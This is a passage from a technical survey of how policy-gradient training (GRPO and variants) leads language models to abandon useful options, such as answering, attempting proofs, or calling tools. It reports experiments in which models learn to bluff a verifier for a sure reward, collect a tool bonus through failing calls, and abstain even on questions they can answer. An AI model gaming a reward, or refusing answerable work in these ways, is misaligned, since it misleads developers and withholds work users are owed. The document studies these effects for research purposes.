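Getting stuck is a problem only if the model has settled on the worse option. Suppose the gamble gives a reward of +1.1 or −0.9 and averages 0.1 more than the safe option, and the policy starts by choosing it 50% of the time. If we treat the walk as continuous, the chance that the gamble's share ever falls to 5% is about one in five at η = 1, where one early loss cuts the share from 50% to about 39%. At η = 0.1, where such a loss cuts it by about one percentage point, the chance is about one in 5,000. Abandoning a better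 gamble through bad luck therefore requires large steps or options that are almost equally good. Luck can also lead the policy to settle on a gamble that is slightly worse than the safe option.

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas et al., 2020) shows that the baseline can cause the same kind of lock-in even when each option's payoff is fixed. The paper studies natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the chosen option, so rare choices change the policy a lot. One option always paid 1, the other always paid 0, and the baseline was −1. Both rewards exceeded the baseline, so whichever option the policy chose became more probable. In three sets of 100 runs, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse option, with the highest share at the largest step size. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the policy has a positive probability of choosing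 the worse option forever.

They call this behaviour committal. A higher baseline makes the policy non-committal, because more rewards fall below the baseline, and each time that happens the policy becomes less likely to repeat the choice it just made. In a second problem, three options gave rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chose them 0.6%, 12% and 88% of the time. With the baseline that minimises the noise in the updates, some of 15 runs ended at the second-best option. All the runs moved towards the best option when the baseline was the policy's average reward. The amount of noise can't explain the difference, because two baselines with equal noise also gave different results.

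Chung and colleagues trace the problem to a vicious cycle in on-policy sampling, where a bad update leads to worse attempts, which lead to more bad updates. The cycle resembles the hot stove effect, but it starts from the order in which the policy tries options and can begin without a disappointing payoff. GRPO is less exposed to this cycle than their first example because its baseline, the group mean, estimates the policy's average reward, and because it uses the plain gradient rather than the natural gradient. When every attempt in a group takes the same sure payoff, GRPO produces no push toward that option, so repeating it does not by itself make the policy more likely to choose it.

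### When GRPO divides by the standard deviation

The results so far leave out group normalisation, which is part of GRPO's original form and changes how it treats risk.

Consider a group in which one attempt takes a gamble and the other n − 1 take a safe option that pays s. If the gamble pays r, the group mean is s + (r − s)/n, and the lone gamble lies (r − s)(n − 1)/n away from it. The standard deviation is |r − s| · √(n − 1)/n. Dividing one by the other cancels the size of the payoff:

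advantage of the lone gamble = +√(n − 1) if r > s, and −√(n − 1) if r < s  (7)

When only one of eight attempts takes the gamble, its advantage is +2.65 if it beats the safe option and −2.65 if it does worse, whether the margin is a hundredth of a point or a thousand points. On average, training therefore reinforces a gamble the model rarely takes only if it beats the safe option more than half the time. The table applies this to two gambles, with a safe option that pays 1.

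| Gamble | Expected payoff | Chance of beating the safe 1 | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 | 3 | 30% | +1.75 | −1.06 |
| 1.2 with probability 0.9, otherwise −10 | 0.08 | 90% | −0.81 | +2.12 |

Group normalisation makes the model less likely to choose the first gamble, even though it is worth three times as much as the safe option, and more likely to choose the second, which is worth almost nothing. More attempts would make both errors more certain, because the average update moves the model in the wrong direction.

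The rule accepts a gamble with a rare disaster and rejects one with a rare prize, so it isn't risk aversion either. The early preferences of inexperienced learners also depend on skew in this way, but here the preference comes from the update and doesn't fade with experience. Clipping may strengthen the preference. When developers take several update steps on one batch, an output with a very large advantage reaches the clipping limit sooner, so a huge prize probably counts for less than its full size.

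Equation (7) applies while the gamble is rare. If the policy gambles in 2% of attempts, 93% of the groups that contain a gamble contain exactly one. As the gamble becomes more common, groups start to include both wins and losses, and the size of the payoffs matters again. For the gamble on 10, the expected push in groups of eight turns positive once the policy takes it in just under half of its attempts. Training drives the gamble out below that rate and makes it more common above it. Whether the model adopts this good gamble depends on how often it gambled at the start, or on an early run of luck that carries it past that rate. This is the closest that GRPO comes to the hot stove effect, because a few early losses can leave a good option below that rate, where training suppresses it. Training still pushes the policy toward the gamble with the disaster even when seven of eight attempts take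 it, because the one safe attempt then has an expected advantage of −1.06.

Che and colleagues derived the lone-attempt result for abstention rewards. Under a rule that gives 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining if the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, this threshold is 0.82. But when a group contains only one answer and the rest are abstentions, the advantage for being right and the penalty for being wrong are equal in size, whatever the value of λ, so the threshold drops to 0.5. Training then encourages a model that has nearly stopped answering to answer questions it gets right 70% of the time, although each such answer loses 0.65 points on average. In large groups, answers to these questions soon stop being rare, and the intended penalty takes effect again. The two effects balance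 when the model answers about once per group. The number of attempts per prompt, which developers choose mainly for reasons of cost and noise, therefore helps determine how often the model guesses.

Bottman and Oblomkov calculated the effect of dividing by each group's reward spread for one of their models, which succeeded in 77% of its attempts at a task where it could instead claim a sure payoff. Without the division, training favours an attempt only if the prize for success is more than about 1.3 times the sure payoff. With the division, any prize above the sure payoff is enough. If every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only by the small gap between the prize and the sure payoff, and dividing by that small spread turns the gap into a large push towards attempting the task. Failed attempts would correct this, but they occur in groups with a larger spread and so count for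 less. Bottman and Oblomkov did not train a model with the division to test this.

Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation of rewards. A developer who keeps that division should expect the chance of winning to determine whether the model learns to favor a gamble it rarely takes. The developer can check this before training by estimating how often the gamble beats the safe option.

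### How avoidance spreads between prompts

The argument so far treats each prompt as if it had its own parameters. But an update on one prompt also changes a language model's choices on other prompts, which has two opposite effects.

Sharing reduces the role of luck. If a batch contains 64 different bugs and the tool's successes on them are independent, the typical error in the batch's average result is an eighth of that for a single bug, so good and bad luck largely cancel before the weights change. Sharing can also bring back an option the model has stopped using. If the model no longer uses the tool for one kind of bug but still uses it for another, successes on the second kind raise the tool's probability for all kinds.

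Avoidance can spread by the same route to prompts where the option works well. Suppose half the bugs are small and half are large, and editing by hand fixes 50% of each. The tool fixes 70% of the small bugs and 10% of the large ones, and the model starts out using it equally often on both. By equation (5), updates on small bugs push the model towards the tool in proportion to 0.2, and updates on large bugs push it away in proportion to 0.4. If an update on large bugs affects the model's choice on small bugs more than half as much as an equal-sized update on small bugs does, the model will use the tool less on small bugs too, even though it is the better choice there.

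The result depends on how closely the model's choices on large and small bugs are linked. If they are not perfectly linked, tool use falls faster on large bugs, until it is so rare there that the tool's failures produce few updates. The updates from small bugs, which favor the tool, then outweigh those from large bugs, and tool use recovers unless it has also become too rare on small bugs. If the model treats all bugs alike, tool use disappears on both.

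Bottman and Oblomkov measured this link in models that judge whether a program is correct or whether a logical statement follows from given rules. They compared the gradients of the model's verdict on two classes of item, such as correct and buggy programs. A value of 0 would mean that updates on one class don't change the verdict on the other, and a value of 1 would mean that they change it as much as updates on that other class do. The values ranged from 0.89 to 1.03 across four models. The models gave one of two verdicts at the start of each answer, which probably makes the link unusually strong. The decision to call a particular tool midway through a long task may depend more on context, and nobody has established a comparable figure for it.

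When training on one prompt strongly affects behaviour on others, a model that rightly learns to abstain on some questions can end up abstaining in general. Che and colleagues prove that a policy with separate parameters for each prompt learns to answer the questions it should and abstain on the rest, except in a narrow band near the threshold between the two. If the parameters are shared and answering every question would lose points on average, the policy drifts towards abstaining on all of them. They confirmed this in language models, which stopped answering questions they could still solve. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* describes a similar "winner-take-all" effect, in which reasoning strategies that work on easily solved problems spread to other problems and displace methods the model had already learned.

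This spread resembles the learning trap in Rich and Gureckis's bee game, where people overgeneralized from accurate results. A model can therefore misjudge an option on some prompts after typical experience with it on others, even if the option isn't risky.

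## Experiments with a sure payoff against an uncertain attempt

Without group normalisation, a policy-gradient learner should on average favour an uncertain option whenever it is worth more than the safe one, however much its payoff varies. Bottman and Oblomkov ran the closest test of this prediction in language models. They trained models to choose between a sure payoff and an attempt that might fail, and varied the reward for success.

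These experiments studied bluffing rather than risk. When a model calls a program buggy and names an input that breaks it, anyone can check by running the program on that input, but no test can prove that a program is correct. If the reward function accepts the answer "correct" without proof, the model gets the reward every time it gives that answer, even when the program has a bug. If it looks for a bug instead, it gets the reward only if it finds one.

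### The break-even point

Most of the experiments use logic problems written in Datalog, a simple rule language. In each problem, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a particular statement follows from them. When it doesn't, the model can bluff by claiming that it does, which always earns a reward of b = 0.6. Or it can say that the statement doesn't follow and list everything that does, which earns r if a checking program accepts the list and 0 otherwise.

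The code experiments use short Python functions, half of which contain one planted error, and the model receives a reward of 0.3 whenever it answers "correct". In other runs, a model answers school math problems from GSM8K or says "I don't know". The sure payoff in these runs comes from abstaining, so the model can take it without bluffing.

An attempt that succeeds with probability p and earns r is worth pr on average, so it breaks even with the sure payoff b when pr/b = 1. With p = 0.77 and b = 0.6, for example, r has to exceed about 0.78 for the attempt to be the better choice on average. A risk-averse learner would need a larger r before it made the attempt, and a risk-seeking one would accept a smaller r.

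Bottman and Oblomkov measured p before training and chose prizes on both sides of break-even. They trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for 30 to 200 steps, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. They count a run as surviving if the final model still chooses the attempt on at least 60% of the relevant held-out problems, and as collapsing if it does so on 20% or less. The table gives the values of pr/b on either side of the switch. "After practice" means that the model had first trained with b = 0, so that bluffing earned nothing, and that this training had raised p.

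| Task and starting model | p before training | Nearest ratio at which every run collapsed | Nearest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two-step proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two-step proofs, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three-step proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three-step proofs, after practice | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
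| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics, with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Many of these figures rest on a single run, but the three-step model had three runs from each of two values of p, with the same payoffs. None of the three runs from p = 0.66 (ratio 0.92) survived, while all three from p = 0.77 (ratio 1.07) did.

### A good option that nearly disappeared

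The code brackets are wide because runs at a ratio of 1.25 had not settled when training ended. Before training, the Qwen coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy. That share fell to almost 0% by step 20, stayed there until step 60, and had recovered to 39% by step 100. So for most of the run, the model avoided an option worth 25% more than the alternative.

This resulted from the updates on correct programs, not from bad luck. The answer "buggy" is never rewarded on those programs, so the updates make it less likely there and, through the shared weights, on buggy programs too. Once the model reliably calls correct programs correct, those updates fade and the 25% advantage takes effect. The shares count only the model's most probable verdict for each program, so even at 0% the model could still make occasional attempts during training, and the recovery depended on them.

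Bottman and Oblomkov confirmed the cause by training the coder on buggy programs alone. At step 10, it called 92% of held-out buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too. Very large prizes also made models misjudge more correct programs. At a ratio of 3, with both kinds of program in training, the two code models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

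### The checker and the lottery

A model can get better at an attempt, so the attempt is not a fixed gamble. To separate the gamble from the improvement, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated some of the logic runs with a lottery in place of the checker. The lottery gave a reward of r with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the model's list was right. The two rewards had the same mean and variance at the start, but only the checker's mean reward rose if the model improved.

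In nine matched pairs of runs below break-even, at ratios from 0.80 to 0.95, every lottery run collapsed. Of the nine runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. A difference in survival this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

The lottery runs measure risk attitude more cleanly because their odds never change. For the two-step model, all four lottery runs collapsed when the gamble's average payoff was 0.95 times the sure payoff. The one run at a ratio of 1.07 did not collapse and ended with attempts on 87% of problems. In that run the gamble was worth 0.64 on average, against a sure 0.60, and its payoff had a standard deviation of 0.35, about eight times the difference between the two. The model's risk premium, if any, was therefore less than 7% of the sure payoff.

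With this training method, choices follow expected payoff closely, but the evidence has gaps. Only two lottery runs had a ratio above 1, and all starting success rates were between 0.66 and 0.86. No run offered a rare, very large prize, whose average value would take many more attempts to estimate, and no experiment changed the spread of the payoffs while holding their average fixed.

Luck decided some outcomes, but only within a narrow range of ratios. Bottman and Oblomkov simulated the training with batch sampling as the only source of randomness. In the simulation, the two-step model with the checker had no chance of surviving at a ratio of 0.80, had a 15% to 59% chance at 0.93, and was nearly certain to survive at 0.95. In the real runs, none of three survived at 0.80, one of two survived at 0.93, and all four survived at 0.95. The two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps.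 Before training the three-step model at 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction that each run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did.

All of this concerns GRPO without the division. With the division, their calculation for the two-step model, explained in the previous section, moves break-even to r = b. At a ratio of 0.80, where every run collapsed, r was 0.621 and b was 0.6, so training with the division should favour the attempt there, even though the attempt is worth only 0.48 on average. The break-even point would also depend on the number of attempts per prompt, how often the model already bluffs, and how success rates vary between problems, so training on two datasets with the same average success rate could lead to opposite choices.

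### What a model loses by giving up

A model that stopped attempting lost nothing in the lottery runs below break-even, because the sure payoff was better, but with the checker it lost the chance to improve. In the four runs at 0.95 where the model kept attempting, its success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which made an attempt worth 6% to 7% more than the bluff.

A success rate can also rise because a model stops attempting the problems it finds hard. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov looked up how often the untrained model had succeeded on the problems the trained model still attempted. Of a 12-point gain in these runs, about 11 points came from getting better at the attempted problems and 1 from choosing easier ones.

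Even an exact estimate of p at the start would have favoured the bluff. The loss therefore resembles the neglect of unpractised options that Denrell and March described, rather than the underestimation of options that had unlucky results.

In the three-step model at 0.92, choices lagged far behind a change in the value of attempting a problem. Between steps 20 and 40, its success rate rose enough to make attempts the better option. But by step 40 the three runs were attempting only 4% to 15% of problems, and by step 160 they had climbed back to between 20% and 47%. During those 120 steps the model chose to attempt problems too rarely, even though it had not been unlucky.

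Training with a larger prize first can prevent this. In one run, the two-step model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 before the ratio was cut to 0.95. The model attempted at least 89% of problems at every later evaluation, while all four runs that started at 0.95 fell below 50% at some point. When the phase at the higher ratio used the lottery, the success rate did not rise, and after the same cut the share of attempts fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. The habit of attempting therefore protected less than improved skill did, though each schedule had only one run.

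The collapsed two-step models still represented the difference between the two kinds of problem. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before training. When they applied it to the collapsed models, it ranked a random pair of problems, one of each kind, in the right order 92% to 99% of the time. This doesn't show whether the models held a false belief about their own chance of success.

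### Refusing questions the model can answer

The average payoff in the mathematics runs does not show that the model stopped answering even problems it had reliably solved before training. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". At the highest penalty, about 9.4, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. Its accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 70% to no more than 80%, and it ended up abstaining on at least 99% of held-out problems. These included every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training, where answering would almost certainly have earned more than abstaining.

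Che and colleagues explain why a model can abandon questions it answers well. In one of their simulations, the model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 20% of the time on the rest, with λ = 4.5. Attempting an easy question earns 0.45 on average, and attempting a hard one loses 3.4. The best policy is to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones. But answering everything loses an average of 1.475 per question, so if both kinds share the same weights, the hard questions dominate the updates and the model answers fewer questions of both kinds.

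The KL anchor pulls the model back toward answering, since the original model answered most questions. But as the previous section explained, when the model stops answering, this pull shrinks by the same factor as the push from the reward. The anchor's penalty for abstaining on everything is also small. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, it is 2.1β per question, where β is the anchor's strength, or 0.02 points at β = 0.01. Answering 88% of the questions in the example would lose about 1.3 points each. Che and colleagues calculate that at this β the anchor would balance the reward only when the model answers about one question in ten trillion.

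Someone watching the training run might see nothing wrong. The average reward starts below 0 and rises towards it, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, because a model that never answers earns exactly 0.

### The 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter runs

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models with a mix of trivia questions that the model usually gets right and ones it usually gets wrong. The first token of each response was a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They compared each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others and did not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalisation cannot explain the results.

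The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with a median probability of answering of 1.000 on 500 held-out questions it could answer. In all three runs, the median fell to 0.008 or less within ten steps and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in a control that removed only the reward updates from the hard questions, so those updates had caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

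The model in the one 7-billion-parameter run was more cautious before training. Given the option to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Training reduced this to about 0.01% within ten steps, and it stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering. By the end, the model's median probability of answering was back at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so it still abstained on some questions it could answer.

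To recover, a policy must learn to treat easy and hard questions differently, but while it answers neither, it receives almost no rewards from which it could learn the difference. Che and colleagues show that, for the policies they analyse, recovery time grows exponentially with the separation needed between easy and hard questions. Bottman and Oblomkov's runs all lasted less than a twentieth of those 6,000 steps, so they would have ended long before a similar recovery.

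This collapse persists for the same reason as the hot stove effect: the model rarely tries the option it avoids. At an answer probability of 0.00002, only about one in 6,000 groups of eight attempts contains an answer. The collapse starts differently, however, because the model never had a run of bad results on the easy questions. It avoids answering them only because it overgeneralises from the hard ones, as the players in Rich and Gureckis's bee game did.

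### Training confidence and deciding later

Che and colleagues propose a repair that takes the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²  (8)

where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term rewards honest confidence, because the best report is the true probability of being right. After training, a separate rule withholds any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ).

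The term α · Y rewards correct answers, and α must exceed 1. With α = 0, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence gets an average reward of 0.76. It would get 1 if it gave answers that were certainly wrong and reported a confidence of 0. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, the two strategies get 1.56 and 1.

Because the model always answers, bad results can't stop it from getting more feedback. In simulations with a strong confidence signal, this method earned 0.194 points per question, compared with 0.199 for the best possible policy. When abstention was an action during training, the model ended up answering nothing. In the language-model runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. The larger model reached 94% accuracy, with 98% of questions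 clearing the threshold.

The confidence in these runs came from a small readout attached to the model's internal state. It is not yet known whether the method works as well when the model has to state its confidence in words instead.

### When abstention stays selective

Other experiments with similar rewards produced models that abstain mainly where they should. Much depends on whether answering every question would bring more reward than abstaining. For example, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train two models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for "I don't know". Before training, when abstention was not an option, Granite-3.3-2B was right on 46.8% of questions and Qwen-3-4B on 67.5%. The second column gives the accuracy above which answering brings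 more reward than abstaining.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite abstains after training | Qwen abstains after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite rarely abstained when its original accuracy was above break-even, but it abstained on most or all questions when that accuracy was below. Qwen's accuracy was above break-even in every row, though only just in the last, and it never stopped answering altogether. In that last row, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% of all questions before training to 10.3% after, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48%. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences may be noise.

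The same condition helps explain the results in *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). The paper trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles with Dr. GRPO, using rewards of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 10% of easier puzzles and 60% of harder ones, and wrong answers fell to about 2%. It also abstained selectively with λ = 2 and λ = 5. With λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

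A model trained with no penalty got about 84% of these puzzles right. At that accuracy, answering everything would earn 0.04 points per puzzle with λ = 5, −0.76 with λ = 10 and −2.36 with λ = 20, so the trouble begins roughly where answering everything starts to lose points. These figures use a trained model's accuracy, so answering everything probably scored lower early in training. Badly formatted or overlong responses also received half the penalty, so wrong answers may not be the only reason for the collapse at λ = 20.

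The recovery at λ = 10 shows that collapse isn't inevitable when answering every problem loses points. Mohamadi and colleagues read the spike as a stage in learning where to abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest it was a race between answers improving and answers disappearing, like the one in their own runs. Their mathematics model had a milder version at λ = 2.9. Answering would have lost points at its original accuracy of 70%, but within 40 steps its accuracy on the problems it answered passed the required 75%, and it went on to answer 94% of held-out problems. It abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts, and on 1% of the rest. A lottery control for abstention could confirm the explanation, but neither team ran one.

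Several methods from 2026 try to influence whether models learn to attempt or abstain. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, KARL's developers found that under a fixed reward, models that abstained too often early in training kept doing so. They therefore separated exploration from a later stage that calibrates abstention. Another method keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate. TruthRL and TIAR, two published successes, used a penalty of only 1. Che and colleagues point out that this penalty requires only 50% accuracy for an attempt to be worthwhile, and that group normalisation doesn't change the requirement at that penalty.

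Well-behaved abstention training can match or outperform confidence reports. Mohamadi and colleagues compared the two on harder mathematics problems with Qwen3.5-4B. When errors carried no penalty, the model trained to abstain matched one that stated its confidence, and whenever errors were penalized, it scored higher. As the penalty λ rose from 0 to 10, its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75%, but it abstained on 34% of problems.

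### Guessing when errors cost nothing

If a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, guessing is the better choice even with a 5% chance of being right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that such grading, in training and in evaluation, rewards confident guessing. Che and colleagues summarise the paper's recommendations as penalising errors, giving partial or no credit for abstaining, and stating the stakes. Consistent with this argument, the logic-puzzle model trained without a penalty almost never abstained and gave wrong answers to about 15% of puzzles. It did not misjudge risk under that reward, since abstaining could never score higher than guessing.

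A model can also keep guessing after a developer adds a penalty if it abstains too rarely to learn from abstaining. On open-ended mathematics, the Granite model of Jha and colleagues said "I don't know" in 0.03% of responses before training, or about once in every 400 groups of eight responses. After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.25, the rate was 0%. When the researchers trained the model before reinforcement learning on examples in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know", it ended up abstaining on 39% of problems, although they had also lowered the abstention reward to −0.5. Here the model neglected the safe option because it rarely chose it at the start, not because of bad luck.

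Telling a model about a penalty in the prompt is a weak substitute for training with one. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and answered more than 10% of questions wrongly. At a penalty of 100, those wrong answers lose over 10 points per question on average, while abstaining loses nothing. The models may still be able to do the arithmetic. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, three models from 2024 earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 8 for a wrong one. They refused at most 22% of hard science questions but declined at least 97% of pure gambles with the same payoffs.

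## Tools and strategies abandoned after early failures

As with Denrell and March's unpractised options, a language model can give up a new tool before it has learned to use it well.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, saw a vision-language model abandon its visual tools during reinforcement learning. The model could enlarge part of an image or select frames from a video before answering. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 7,500 worked examples, 5,500 of which used these operations. They then trained it with GRPO, sampling eight responses per question and rewarding correct answers. Within 240 update steps, the share of responses that used a visual operation fell from about 55% to zero.

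Su and colleagues give two causes that reinforce each other. The model reasons better in text than with the new operations, so responses that use them earn less reward. Many training questions also don't require a closer look, so the model can do well without learning to take one. Su and colleagues call this a learning trap, as Rich and Gureckis did with the bee game. They attribute it to a lack of practice, whereas the bee players overgeneralised.

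They measured the handicap in the original model, before the worked examples. When the prompt described the operations, the model used them in 20.2% of its responses. Of those responses, 40.6% ran into an error, 36.2% gave a wrong answer, and 23.2% were correct, compared with 49.5% of responses that used text alone. Aversion to variation can't explain a preference for text here, because the reward varies more for text responses (a variance of 0.25, against 0.18 for responses that used the operations).

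### Paying the model to practise

The remedy in *Pixel Reasoner* is a bonus for using a visual operation, paid only while few responses to the same question do so:

reward = correctness + α · max(H − u, 0) · z + β · min(N − n, 0)  (9)

Here u is the share of responses to the question that use a visual operation, z is 1 if this response uses one and 0 if not, and n is the number of operations in it. The target H was 0.3, with α = 0.5, β = 0.05 and N = 1. If one of eight responses zooms in, it gets a bonus of 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.125), or 0.0875. If two do, each gets 0.025, and if three or more do, the bonus is zero. The last term subtracts 0.05 for every operation after the first.

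A bonus of 0.0875 is small next to the original model's 26-point gap in accuracy. It probably matters most when all eight responses are right or all are wrong, because it is then the only difference between their rewards. With the group normalisation in GRPO's original form, if only one response in such a group zoomed in, it would have an advantage of 2.65.

With the bonus, usage fell for the first 50 steps, stayed roughly level for about 150 more, and then climbed to around 80%. The correctness reward must have driven most of that climb, since the bonus stops at 30% usage. This is good evidence that the model had lacked practice with the operations, and that the correctness reward reinforced their use once the model could use them well.

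The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks, except for InfographicVQA, where the score also gives credit for near matches.

| Training | V* (small details) | TallyQA (counting) | MVBench (video) | InfographicVQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 79.0 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 74.3 | 70.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without the bonus | 81.1 | 71.8 | 66.4 | 80.7 | 75.0 |
| With the bonus, no worked examples | 81.7 | 72.2 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 75.2 |
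| With the bonus, no examples of corrected mistakes | 80.1 | 69.8 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 72.9 |
| Full method | 84.3 | 73.8 | 67.8 | 84.0 | 77.5 |

Reinforcement learning without the bonus raised the average by 5 points even though the model gave up the visual operations, and the full method added another 2.5. Even with the bonus, usage fell from about 20% to zero when the worked examples were left out. The model that had seen no corrected mistakes collected the bonus without learning the skill, by making calls that failed, ignoring the error messages and answering from text.

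### Search, coding and small models

*MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drift in small language models that solve mathematics problems with Python tools. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model called tools more often than its 235-billion-parameter teacher but solved fewer problems. When training rewarded only the final answer, small models learned to avoid the tools.

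MENTOR adds a reward for using the same set of tools as the teacher and another for making only calls that run without error. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 21.3% on mathematics before training, 26.1% after outcome-only training and 28.6% with MENTOR. The extra 2.5 points may not come from practice alone, because the teacher's choices also indicate which tools suit a problem.

Adding only the reward for error-free calls did not stop the drift, and accuracy on questions that require looking up documents fell from 18.2% to 8.6%. Under Choi and colleagues' definition, a response with no tool calls earns this reward automatically, so avoiding tools guarantees the reward and each call risks losing it.

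In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), a search agent stopped using its search tool during outcome-based training, and its accuracy fell. The share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% at step 300 to 100% at step 400. Accuracy on a fixed set of 1,000 questions fell from 26.0% to 21.8% between those steps, and to 19.2% by step 500. Only half of the attempts at step 300 produced a final answer, compared with 99% once the agent had stopped searching. If only finished attempts can be correct, about 52% of the finished ones were right at step 300 and 22% at step 400, although the questions the agent finished at step 300 may have been easier. The agent may have dropped search because searching often kept it from finishing.

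Rising accuracy during training can hide a loss of tool use. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the existing ReTool method got better at its training problems but answered without tools more and more often. When trained with a different rule for assigning credit, the model kept using tools and did better on held-out tests.

Tool use can also grow or recover during training. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a coding agent ran the test suite in 85.0% of attempts before training and 93.6% after. The share of attempts in which it reproduced a failure before editing rose from 6.7% to 11.2%, so an initially rare strategy can become more common. The web-programming agent in *WebCoder* (2026) used its screenshot tool less during a drop in reward around steps 8 to 11, but its use of the tool recovered within a few steps.

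A narrower choice of tools can also be harmless. The 14-billion-parameter code-search agent in *CodeScout* (2026) began with many command-line programs but relied mostly on two, ripgrep and sed, after about 200 steps. The agent used grep less over time, but it may have lost little because ripgrep does much the same job.

Some collapses have causes other than neglect of a useful option. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces failures to training that makes control tokens too probable, which disrupts the structure of tool calls. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a slide-making agent ended up calling only a review tool that always succeeded, while the tools needed to produce the slides could fail and lose points. The reward included 0.01 for each successful step, so training was not based on outcomes alone. The average reward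 rose from about −1 towards 0 during the collapse, much as it does when a model learns to abstain on everything.

### Fewer hypotheses and less backtracking

A model can also drop a way of reasoning. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to logic puzzles, then trained it on puzzles with GSPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. They used a classifier to label each passage of the model's reasoning by its function, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking.

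Reinforcement learning on the puzzles cut both hypothesising and backtracking there by at least 95% within 20 steps. On hard olympiad mathematics, which was not part of this training, hypothesising fell from 2.0 to 0.6 episodes per solution attempt and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. The model instead worked through longer chains of computing and checking. The share of mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%.

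Maniparambil and colleagues then trained a second copy with a novelty bonus for correct responses only. They scored each response by the average surprisal of its 100 least probable tokens under the model from before reinforcement learning. A response gained or lost up to 0.2 points depending on whether it scored above or below the average for correct answers to the same puzzle. Backtracking returned to its earlier level, hypothesising recovered to about 60% of its own earlier level, and the share of mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts reached 36%.

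The evidence that the restored habits caused this gain is weak. Of 100 problems, 16 were solved only by the copy with the bonus and 9 only by the ordinary copy. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 23% of the time. On those 16 problems, sequences of steps that signal a change of approach appeared in 3 of the 24 successful attempts and 8 of the 488 failed ones. They were more common in successful attempts, but 21 of the 24 did not contain them.

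Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model dropped these habits because, once it could usually pick a good approach to the puzzles, considering others took effort and rarely changed the result. The puzzle scores partly fit this explanation. The ordinary copy averaged 64% across the four kinds of puzzle, while the copy with the bonus averaged 57% when its mathematics score was highest. But the copy with the bonus did better on two of the four.

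### When dropping the tool costs little

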